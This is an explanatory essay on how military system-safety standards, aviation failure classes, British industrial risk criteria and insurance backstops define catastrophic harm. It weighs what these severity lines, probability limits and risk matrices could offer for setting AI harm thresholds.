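# How Safety-Critical Industries and Insurers Define Catastrophe, and What Transfers to AI Harm Thresholds

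## What a severity line is and what it decides

Engineers, safety regulators and insurers have to decide how bad an outcome must be before special rules apply to it, and they usually do this by setting a severity line. A severity line is a stated amount of harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, at which an outcome moves into a worse class or triggers a duty or a payment. The US military draws severity lines for its equipment, aviation authorities for aircraft, and British and Dutch regulators for chemical plants and similar sites. Insurers and governments draw them for losses too large for private companies to carry alone. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the legislators who regulate them, have begun to draw their own, for example at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The older fields have decades of practice with the problems these lines raise, though not all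 of that practice suits AI.

### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for safety work on military systems, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that results in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. A fuel tank beside a workshop is a hazard, and a fire starting there would be a mishap.

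Deciding what to call the hazard is partly a matter of convenience. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it regulates danger at work, takes up a similar case, the storage of a flammable liquid. HSE treats the storage as the hazard because an operator can change it, by keeping less of the liquid, switching to a safer one or building a better tank. One could argue instead that the true hazard is the liquid's flammability and that storing it is incidental.

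Severity is the size of the harm that a mishap could do. Many standards sort possible outcomes into ranked classes, called severity categories, and a severity line is then the border between two of them. A tank that has never leaked may still belong in the worst category because of the harm a leak could do. Insurers, by contrast, apply their lines after a loss, once the total cost is known.

Probability is how likely the mishap is over a stated period. The military standard uses the life of an item or a whole fleet, aviation authorities use an hour of flight, and HSE uses a year. Mixing these up produces large errors. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has a one-in-a-million chance of some failure in each hour, it will have that failure about once in 330 years, not once in a million years.

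Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines *risk* (2013) as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...", and the Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. HSE often uses "risk" to mean only the chance that a hazard will cause a stated harm. General management standards define it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower safety definition for AI, which combines probability and severity, since the aim there is to protect people. On that definition, a severity line alone does not limit risk, because an outcome far beyond the line can be too improbable to require action.

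A common single-number measure of risk is expected deaths, the average number of deaths per year. Suppose a chemical plant has a fire that kills two people about once in ten years and an explosion that kills 100 about once in a thousand years. The fire contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 expected deaths a year and the explosion 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, for a total of 0.3. A second plant has the same fire risk, but its explosion kills 1,000 people about once in 10,000 years, so its total is also 0.3. People disagree about whether the second plant is worse, but a measure based only on expected deaths treats them as equal. A severity line at 500 deaths distinguishes them because only the second plant's explosion would exceed it.

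The same arithmetic works for other harms. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use it for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each route to harm they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and by the harm each success does (h):

E[H] = N × P × h

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. To use invented figures, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model lets them attempt 2,000 and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, and AI accounts for the extra $40 million.

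### Powers of ten and logarithmic scales

Harms and probabilities in this field vary enormously, so specialists write them as powers of ten. A thousand is 10³, and one in a thousand is 10⁻³. An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten. HSE sets the highest yearly risk of death for workers at 1 in 1,000 and the limit for the public an order of magnitude lower, at 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴.

A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same width. On an ordinary scale with a loss of $10 million ten centimetres from zero, $1 million is at one centimetre and $100,000 is at one millimetre, where it is hard to see. On a logarithmic scale, these three losses are equally spaced, and the midpoint between $1 million and $10 million is about $3.2 million. The logarithmic scale also keeps small errors in proportion. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration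 to aircraft makers, allows a calculated probability to miss its target by a factor of three for the most serious kinds of failure. That margin is small because the targets are a factor of 100 apart.

### What people use a severity line for

The mildest use of a severity line is to rank hazards for attention. Under the military standard, a team gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a matrix combines these into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A catastrophic mishap that is very improbable is rated Medium, and so is a marginal one that is likely to happen sometime in the life of the equipment. Moving a hazard over a severity line tends to raise its priority but does not forbid anything.

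Aviation authorities use severity to set how rare an outcome must be. An aircraft maker identifies each failure condition, meaning the effect that one or more failures would have on the aircraft and the people in or near it, and classifies it by how bad that effect would be. The class determines the highest probability the FAA will allow. If a condition moves into a worse class, the maker has to show that it is rarer, which may mean adding a backup system.

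HSE sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable to decide whether an activity may go on at all. A risk is "tolerable" if people will live with it for the sake of the benefits, provided that somebody is keeping it under control. An operator in the tolerable band must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE's limit combines a number of deaths with a yearly frequency. HSE also warns against treating its figures as rigid benchmarks.

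A severity line can also decide who pays. The US government backs terrorism insurance by promising to cover losses above what private insurers carry. Under the US Treasury's *TRIA Consolidated Statute*, the Treasury Secretary cannot certify an act as terrorism unless insured losses exceed $5 million. Before any federal money is released, the year's losses must also reach a trigger of $200 million and each insurer must meet a deductible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. Insurers consider probability carefully when they set premiums, but none of these conditions involves it because they are applied after the losses have occurred.

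Finally, legislators use severity lines to trigger legal duties. Anterola and colleagues cite two American state laws on AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which oblige developers to address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The line determines which possible harms a company has to address, even if none has happened yet.

The four older approaches compare as follows.

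| Field | Unit of harm | Does probability enter? | What crossing the line causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military systems | Death, injury, environmental damage or dollars | Yes, as a separate rating that users combine with severity | The hazard moves into a worse category and usually ranks higher |
| Civil aviation | Effects on the aircraft, its crew and other people | Yes, each class has a maximum probability | The maker must show that the failure condition is rarer |
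| British and Dutch industrial safety | Deaths in one accident | Yes, the line pairs deaths with yearly frequency | The regulator treats the risk as too high |
| Insurance and government backstops | Usually money lost | Not in the trigger | The scheme pays, or the cost passes to another payer |

Because severity lines serve different purposes, the same outcome can be catastrophic under one and unremarkable under another. A single death is enough for the military's worst category. The FAA's definitions put a failure that kills one airline passenger and nobody else one class below catastrophic, which requires at least two deaths. One death at a chemical plant falls far short of HSE's criterion for multiple deaths, though other HSE rules cover it. The number of deaths does not count towards the trigger for the American terrorism backstop. An explosion that destroys $300 million of insured property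 and kills no one is catastrophic on the military's scale and could pass the backstop's trigger if terrorists set it off, but it does not meet HSE's criterion for multiple deaths.

The military standard and HSE's figure serve different purposes, so the difference between them doesn't show that the US military values life more than HSE does. The military standard sorts hazards, and its users lose little by putting every potentially fatal one in the top category. HSE's figure helps decide whether a plant may keep operating as it is, and a regulator who ruled out every plant that might conceivably kill one person would have to close practically all of them.

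A number taken from one field makes little sense without knowledge of how that field used it. For example, HSE's criterion and the two state laws on AI both use the figure of 50 deaths, but they are less alike than the shared number makes them look. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years, while the state laws attach no frequency to the figure.

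### Why AI developers need severity lines

AI companies have publicly promised to draw such lines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, where "frontier" means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to monitor how close their models came to them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

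This is HSE's question of whether an activity may go on, the most demanding use of a severity line. Yet the text contains no number of deaths, sum of money or frequency. It lets companies define their thresholds by the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Governments also set no figures. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

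Two years after Seoul, Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and often relied on private tests that outsiders could not check. Even a company that specifies an amount of harm may not specify its probability. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, partly because those figures come without a probability. There is also disagreement about which harms belong on the scale. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes severe harm to human rights and equality, which a count of deaths cannot measure.

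Three kinds of threshold come up in these debates. A risk threshold is a limit on AI risk, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards or stop. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate roles. Compute is easy to measure, even early in development, but it is a very rough guide to danger, so the paper recommends using it only as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act uses it this way at 10²⁵ operations, as did an American executive order at 10²⁶ until it was rescinded in January 2025. Capability tests are more closely tied to harm, but they still miss a good deal, such as how many people want to misuse the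 model and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly. It might require, for instance, that a new system not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. However, nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably for AI.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A developer first sets a limit on risk, stated as an amount of harm and its likelihood. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer mainly relies on when deciding what to build and release.

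The first step needs a severity line. Developers who skip it and start from capabilities still need one to identify which capabilities could cause harm on a large enough scale to worry about. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and rarely asked how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make capability thresholds too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model, or society may strengthen its defences before they do.

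## The US military's hazard categories, in which one death is catastrophic

The US Department of Defense sorts hazards using a standard called MIL-STD-882E. System safety engineers have used an edition of it since 1969, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (Walker, 2012), a conference talk on how the department wrote the current edition. The standard covers anything the military buys, including missiles and software, and contractors must follow it once the department writes it into their contracts.

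### The four severity categories

For each hazard, a safety team works out what harm a mishap could do to people, the environment and property. The worst of these harms determines the hazard's category. The table gives the criteria and the dollar limits from the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000).

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Money lost, 2012 edition | Money lost, 2000 edition |
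|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more | Over $1 million |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million | $200,000 to $1 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $200,000 |
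| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal | Under $100,000 | $2,000 to $10,000 |

Suppose a surveillance drone's battery could catch fire while a technician is charging it. The fire would destroy about $300,000 of equipment, which on its own would make the hazard Marginal. But the fire could also kill the technician, so the team rates the hazard Catastrophic.

Nearly any heavy machine could conceivably kill someone, so the number of hazards rated catastrophic depends on how teams interpret the word "could". In 2000 the department told them to rate the "most reasonable credible mishap", which excludes freak accidents but still requires them to judge what is credible.

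In 2012 the department raised the dollar limits, multiplying the minimum loss for Catastrophic by ten and for Critical by five. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), another talk from the same conference, explains that military projects had grown more expensive. The new limits are also a factor of ten apart. The criteria for injury and death barely changed, so the minimum loss ranked alongside one death rose from $1 million to $10 million. In 2000 the dollar figures were suggestions, and the department expected managers to adjust them to the size of each system. Since 2012 teams have had to use the standard's categories unless their military service or agency formally approves a different set.

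### Probability and the matrix

The team next rates how likely the mishap is. The mandatory part of the standard describes the likelihood levels only in words, but an appendix gives example figures. Teams should use real frequency data where they have any and must write down any numerical definitions they adopt. The matrix below combines the two ratings, using the appendix's figures.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
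|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and protective equipment, however effective, never move a hazard to that level.

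If the drone's battery has a 0.0005 chance of a fatal fire over its life, the hazard is Catastrophic and Remote, and its risk level in the matrix is Serious. A fleet of 1,000 such drones would have an expected 0.5 fatal fires, so the standard has separate descriptions for fleets, in which a Remote mishap is one that "can reasonably be expected to occur".

The verbal definitions of the probability levels do not always match the figures. A Probable mishap "will occur several times in the life of an item", but the corresponding figure is a probability between 1% and 10%, and the department stated in 2000 that this was the probability over the item's life. Something that will happen several times has a probability close to 100%. Two teams could therefore rate the same hazard differently if one used the words and the other used the figures. Walker lists the probability levels among reviewers'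 concerns about the 2012 draft, which received 522 comments in its final round.

### Who accepts the risk

After rating a hazard, the team tries to remove it. If it can't, it works down a list of remedies in order of preference: change the design, add a safety device, add a warning device, and finally rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, teams should avoid relying on that last group alone. The standard gives little guidance on which remedies suit which level of risk, so *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) draws on a car-industry standard.

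Some risk usually remains, and an official must formally accept it before the system exposes anyone to it. Higher risks require more senior officials. In the example the Department of Defense gave in 2000, the head of acquisition for a military service or agency accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, accepts Serious ones, and the project's own manager accepts Medium ones. The 2012 edition refers to a separate instruction, number 5000.02, for the list of who accepts each level. It also requires a representative of the system's future users to agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

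Local commands can adapt these rules. A May 2026 U.S. Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, relabels the standard's Serious risks as Medium and lets a group or division commander accept them. The centre's commander accepts High risks, and the centre does not have to consult anyone outside it first.

### Where the revision stands

The department has amended the 2012 edition once, in September 2023. Hales (2023) says in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that this amendment, Change 1, was meant to add requirements to reduce harm to civilians. The other changes were minor, and Hales mentions none that affect the severity categories or the matrix.

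A full revision, 882F, has moved slowly. US law requires federal agencies to use private standards where practical, so a working group first looked for one that could replace 882E. It considered 31 and found only one plausible candidate. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), specialists had found 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. The Air Force was to write 882F in stages, but only if the working group recommended it and a standards council approved. The Air Force supplement of May 2026 still cites 882E with Change 1.

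### How the standard treats software

The matrix requires a probability, but the Department of Defense does not try to estimate one for software. It says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from past data. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware such as pumps and switches breaks at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of design flaws, which can be removed only by changing the design.

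A team therefore asks how much control the software has over dangerous equipment and combines the answer with the severity of the possible mishap. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work. (Aviation authorities also set the rigor of software work according to severity.)

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
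| 1. Autonomous: the software controls dangerous equipment, and nothing else can reliably step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete each command, and several independent protections exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
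| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

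The index doesn't measure risk, and a low number doesn't mean that the design is unacceptable. But if a team leaves index 1 tasks undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The project manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a case for a senior official to accept a High risk. If tasks at index 2, 3 or 4 are left undone, the rating is Serious, Medium or Low, respectively.

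### An AI system that acts without approval

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) identifies these control categories as relevant to AI. Suppose an air base lets an AI system run its fuel store. The system reads the gauges, decides which tanks to fill, and opens valves and starts pumps without human approval. If it overfills a tank, the fuel could ignite and kill workers, so the severity is Catastrophic.

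The control category depends on what else could stop the overflow. If nothing else could stop it in time, the software is autonomous and its index is 1. Suppose the base fits a float switch that cuts the pump when a tank is nearly full, and the AI system cannot override it. The software is then semi-autonomous, because an independent mechanism has time to act. The index is still 1, because both categories have an index of 1 when a death is possible. The software therefore needs as much work as before, even though the switch makes a fire less likely.

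To reach index 2, the base would have to make the system wait for an operator to complete each command, and add several independent protections. If the system only offered advice that the operator could safely ignore, the index would be 3. But software that displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately counts as semi-autonomous, because a missing or late warning would allow the mishap. A base that used its AI system only to warn of overfull tanks could therefore still be at index 1.

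The index 1 tasks are difficult to do for modern AI. The code that runs a neural network is short and fairly ordinary, but the network's behavior depends mainly on billions of numbers learned in training, which nobody can yet review line by line as an engineer reviews code. If the team concludes that it cannot complete the analysis, the standard does not forbid the system, but the team records a High risk and a senior official decides whether to accept that risk.

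### The case against the matrix

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of such tables. It shows that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher and can give the same rating to risks of very different size. Both faults appear in the military's matrix if one calculates each risk's expected loss from the appendix's figures.

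The matrix can rate one hazard above another that has a much larger expected loss. A mishap that would cost $10 million and has a probability of 0.0011 is Catastrophic and Occasional, so the matrix rates it High. Its expected loss is $11,000. A mishap that would cost $9.9 million and has a probability of 0.009 is Critical and Occasional, so the matrix rates it only Serious, although its expected loss is $89,100, about eight times as large. A $900,000 mishap with a probability of 0.5 is also Serious, and its expected loss is $450,000, about 41 times that of the hazard rated High.

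A team can also lower its ratings, without making workers any safer, by describing its hazards more finely. A fatal hazard with a probability of 0.005 is rated High. If the team splits that hazard into ten separate causes, each with a probability of 0.0005, it has ten hazards rated Serious instead.

The larger problem is that the top category has no upper limit. One death and a million deaths are both Catastrophic, so only probability can give them different risk levels. A 1-in-500 chance of killing one person is High. A 1-in-2-million chance of killing a million people is Improbable and therefore only Medium, although its expected deaths are 250 times as high (0.5 against 0.002). Under the example from 2000, the head of acquisition would have to accept the risk to one person, but the project's own manager could accept the risk to a million.

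Defenders of the matrix can reply that it was never meant to measure expected loss. In 2000 the Department of Defense said the matrix was for setting priorities for corrective action and telling management about risks. A rough ranking is enough for those purposes. The $10 million and $9.9 million hazards both fall in the top two levels, where a senior official must sign off and the users' representative must agree.

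They can add that the inputs are usually rough too. Early in a design, engineers can seldom put a number on a mishap's probability, and if their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, an eightfold difference in expected loss may not be real. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) defends the logarithmic spacing of the categories and levels on similar grounds, arguing that it suits the differences people can discern intuitively. The matrix also doesn't have to settle every decision. In 2000 the department allowed teams to consider how many people a hazard exposed, and to use social, economic and political factors to choose between hazards with the same rating.

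This is a good defence of the matrix for the hazards it usually handles, such as a battery fire or a faulty ejection seat, where the worst credible outcome is a handful of deaths and a lost aircraft. The defence is much weaker for the top category, which includes both one death and a million. Those outcomes differ by six orders of magnitude, and imprecise estimates don't justify grouping them together. A project could ask its service to approve a matrix with categories above Catastrophic, but the standard provides none.

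### The case for borrowing the standard for AI

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* was an early attempt to list the hazards of a general-purpose model using the methods of safety engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, Pamela Mishkin and colleagues published it in 2022. They had developed the framework at OpenAI for Codex, an early model, now long out of date, that wrote short pieces of code.

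A year later, Khlaaf recommended building AI risk frameworks on MIL-STD-882E. Other AI researchers had borrowed methods that trace the failure of individual parts. Khlaaf considered these unsuitable because they treat breakdowns as random and miss problems that arise from the system as a whole. Cybersecurity methods mainly protect a system from its surroundings, but the worry with AI is often that the system will harm its surroundings. The military standard starts from the harm a system could do, whatever the cause.

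Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms some groups. The paper rates the severity as Critical, a category it rewrites to include incitement, radicalisation and discrimination that may injure several people. It rates the likelihood as Occasional, but defines that as 0.001 to 0.1, which also covers the military's Probable level. On the same matrix, a Critical hazard with a probability of 0.05 would be High under the military's likelihood bands but Serious under Khlaaf's. Anyone who borrows the matrix has to make such choices again, and each can move a hazard up or down a level.

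Khlaaf also says that developers should first specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, because a team can only list hazards for a system with a defined use. The fuel store was simple to rate because its tanks, pumps and workers were all known. General-purpose AI does not easily meet this condition, since a chatbot that millions of people use for whatever they like has too many possible hazards for anyone to list.

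*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the fullest argument for holding AI to established standards. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the risks people already accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept.

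Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now choose for themselves how much risk is tolerable, and test general ability instead of analyzing specific hazards. The companies also make promises that nobody can check. For example, they say a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define the term or attach a number to it. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They reject competition with China as an excuse, since the older thresholds date from an arms race with the Soviet Union. They also warn that civilian regulators often follow military practice, so weaker standards for military AI could spread to power grids and policing. They want governments to keep the existing standards, apply them to AI in each specific use, and set tolerances for AI through public deliberation.

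Their complaint about undefined promises is well founded, and MIL-STD-882E would help with it. A developer who followed the standard would have to define "catastrophic", record each hazard and name the person who accepted it. But the standard sets no limit of the kind Starr proposed. Khlaaf and Myers West cite it in a footnote as defining "thresholds for acceptable risk", whereas the Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces this to the needs of combat, where the military may knowingly take a risk to get a weapon it urgently needs. A sufficiently senior official can accept any risk in the matrix, even a High risk of a Catastrophic mishap.

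## Aviation's failure classes, in which worse outcomes must be rarer

Civil aviation authorities set a limit for each class of failure in advance, and the aircraft's maker has to meet it. In the US military, by contrast, a senior official decides whether to accept a catastrophic risk.

### The five classes

The FAA sorts failure conditions in airliners and other large aircraft into five classes by their effects on the aircraft, the flight crew and everyone else.

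| Class | Aircraft | Flight crew | Passengers and others | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Works as normal | No extra work | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Discomfort or significantly more work | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
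| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Too distressed or overworked to do their tasks reliably | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacity | Two or more deaths | 1 in a billion |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* legally defines the three worst classes and describes their probabilities only in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. A hazardous one may happen a few times across all those aircraft. The numerical probabilities and the two mildest classes come from non-binding FAA guidance, and manufacturers can propose other ways to comply.

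The words and numbers roughly agree, unlike those for the military's Probable level. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. At the maximum allowed rates, a hazardous failure condition would happen nine times on average and a catastrophic one 0.09 times.

The limits are averages per flight hour, but a manufacturer can't average a brief risk over a whole flight. If a failure matters only during landing, for example, the manufacturer has to meet the limit for each landing.

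Classifying a failure condition takes judgment. A broken entertainment system has no safety effect. The loss of a warning signal counts as major unless the maker can show otherwise, because the crew can't respond to a problem they don't know about. Makers also have to consider bad weather, the phase of flight and anything else that could make the failure worse. Several minor failures may also add up to a catastrophic one.

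Two deaths are enough for the catastrophic class, so the "relatively small number of persons" who may die in a hazardous failure is in practice one. A failure that would kill two people has the same probability limit as one that would kill everyone on board. The military's top category also doesn't separate small death tolls from large ones, but this matters less in aviation because an airliner carries hundreds of people, not millions.

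### How the meaning of catastrophic changed

The FAA used to define catastrophe by what happened to the aircraft. *System Design Analysis* (1982) sorted an aircraft's functions into non-essential, essential and critical, and called a function critical if its failure would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". In 1988 the FAA used the same test to define catastrophic failure conditions. All other failure conditions were classed as minor or major, and the major class ranged from those that caused some discomfort to those that left the crew too overworked to do its job.

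In 2024 the FAA began defining catastrophic failures by whether they would cause deaths, and it made hazardous failures a separate class, as European regulators had done all along. A failure that would prevent a safe landing still normally counts as catastrophic, but other failures now can too. Suppose a faulty cabin system leaks a gas that kills three passengers, while the pilots, who have their own oxygen, land normally. Under the 1988 wording, this was a major failure condition and had only to be "improbable", which meant a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. It is now catastrophic, and the limit is 10,000 times lower.

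### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were writing safety rules for the supersonic airliner Concorde. According to the FAA, they estimated that severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that a new design should therefore have fewer than one severe accident caused by its systems per 10 million hours.

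At first this limit applied to all of an aircraft's catastrophic failure conditions added together. Checking the total meant analysing every one of them, which was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Only part of this rests on evidence.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
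|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million hours | Accident history, rounded to a power of ten |
| Share caused by systems | 10% | Rough estimate |
| Limit for a new design | 1 per 10 million hours | Policy choice that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones |
| Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | 100 | Assumption |
| Division among them | Equal | Assumption |

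Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities later published the same derivation and said they had "arbitrarily" assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at its limit, its systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, the same rate the British had counted from all causes. Even with 100, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described above would suffer nine catastrophic accidents over its life.

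The FAA replies that the figures are not targets for accident rates. It has kept them since the 1970s because, together with other rules and engineering judgment, they have produced an acceptable safety record. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the figures, but it doesn't show that they caused the record, which must be partly due to rules that would apply whatever the figures were.

### Single failures and hidden failures

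The most important of these is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A maker must assume that any one part could fail on any flight and design the aircraft to survive it. If a valve's failure alone could bring the aircraft down, the design doesn't comply, even if the maker calculates that the valve will fail once in a trillion hours, a thousand times less often than the limit allows.

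The FAA makes an exception when any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not happen, but the maker may not argue this from a probability calculation. In 1988 the FAA added that a long service history without the failure "can never be enough". Separate rules cover a few dangers, such as bursting engine rotors.

The FAA also treats several failures as one if the maker cannot show that they are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one pump failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire or a shared power supply, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. Makers therefore have to look for shared causes, including mistakes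 in design and maintenance.

A backup is little use if it has already failed without anyone noticing. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a hidden failure, present on a tenth of all flights, and a second failure with a probability of 1 in 100 million per hour. The combination just meets the limit of 1 in a billion per hour, but on a tenth of flights the second failure alone would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

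The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that introduced the current classes, says that poorly controlled hidden failures had contributed to accidents and incidents, and that the old regulations let the FAA approve designs with this weakness. Makers must now eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical, for example by adding monitors that alert the crew. Where they can't, the FAA generally expects the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to be no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check every 100 hours. If one hidden failure and one other failure are enough to cause a catastrophe, the maker must also show that extra protection would be impractical. These probability limits apply on top of the one-in-a-billion limit, so makers can't neglect a backup just because the second failure is very rare.

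Human error is harder to fit into the scheme, because the FAA does not think probabilities can usefully be assigned to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. Manufacturers instead consult pilots and other specialists, and sometimes run simulator tests, to check that a crew would recognise a failure and have time to respond. If the crew would, the analysis assumes that it responds correctly.

### Why testing can't confirm the figure

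Engineers can combine the measured failure rates of pumps and switches to estimate the chance that several fail together. Software fails because of design flaws that only particular inputs trigger. A failure rate of one in a billion per hour is far too low to measure by running the software and counting failures.

If software fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that software with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

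e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For one in a billion, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the same number of hours from an industrial safety standard. Even with 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, the test would take 1,000 years, and any failure or change to the software would normally mean starting again.

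Two papers from 1993 made this objection famous. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years.

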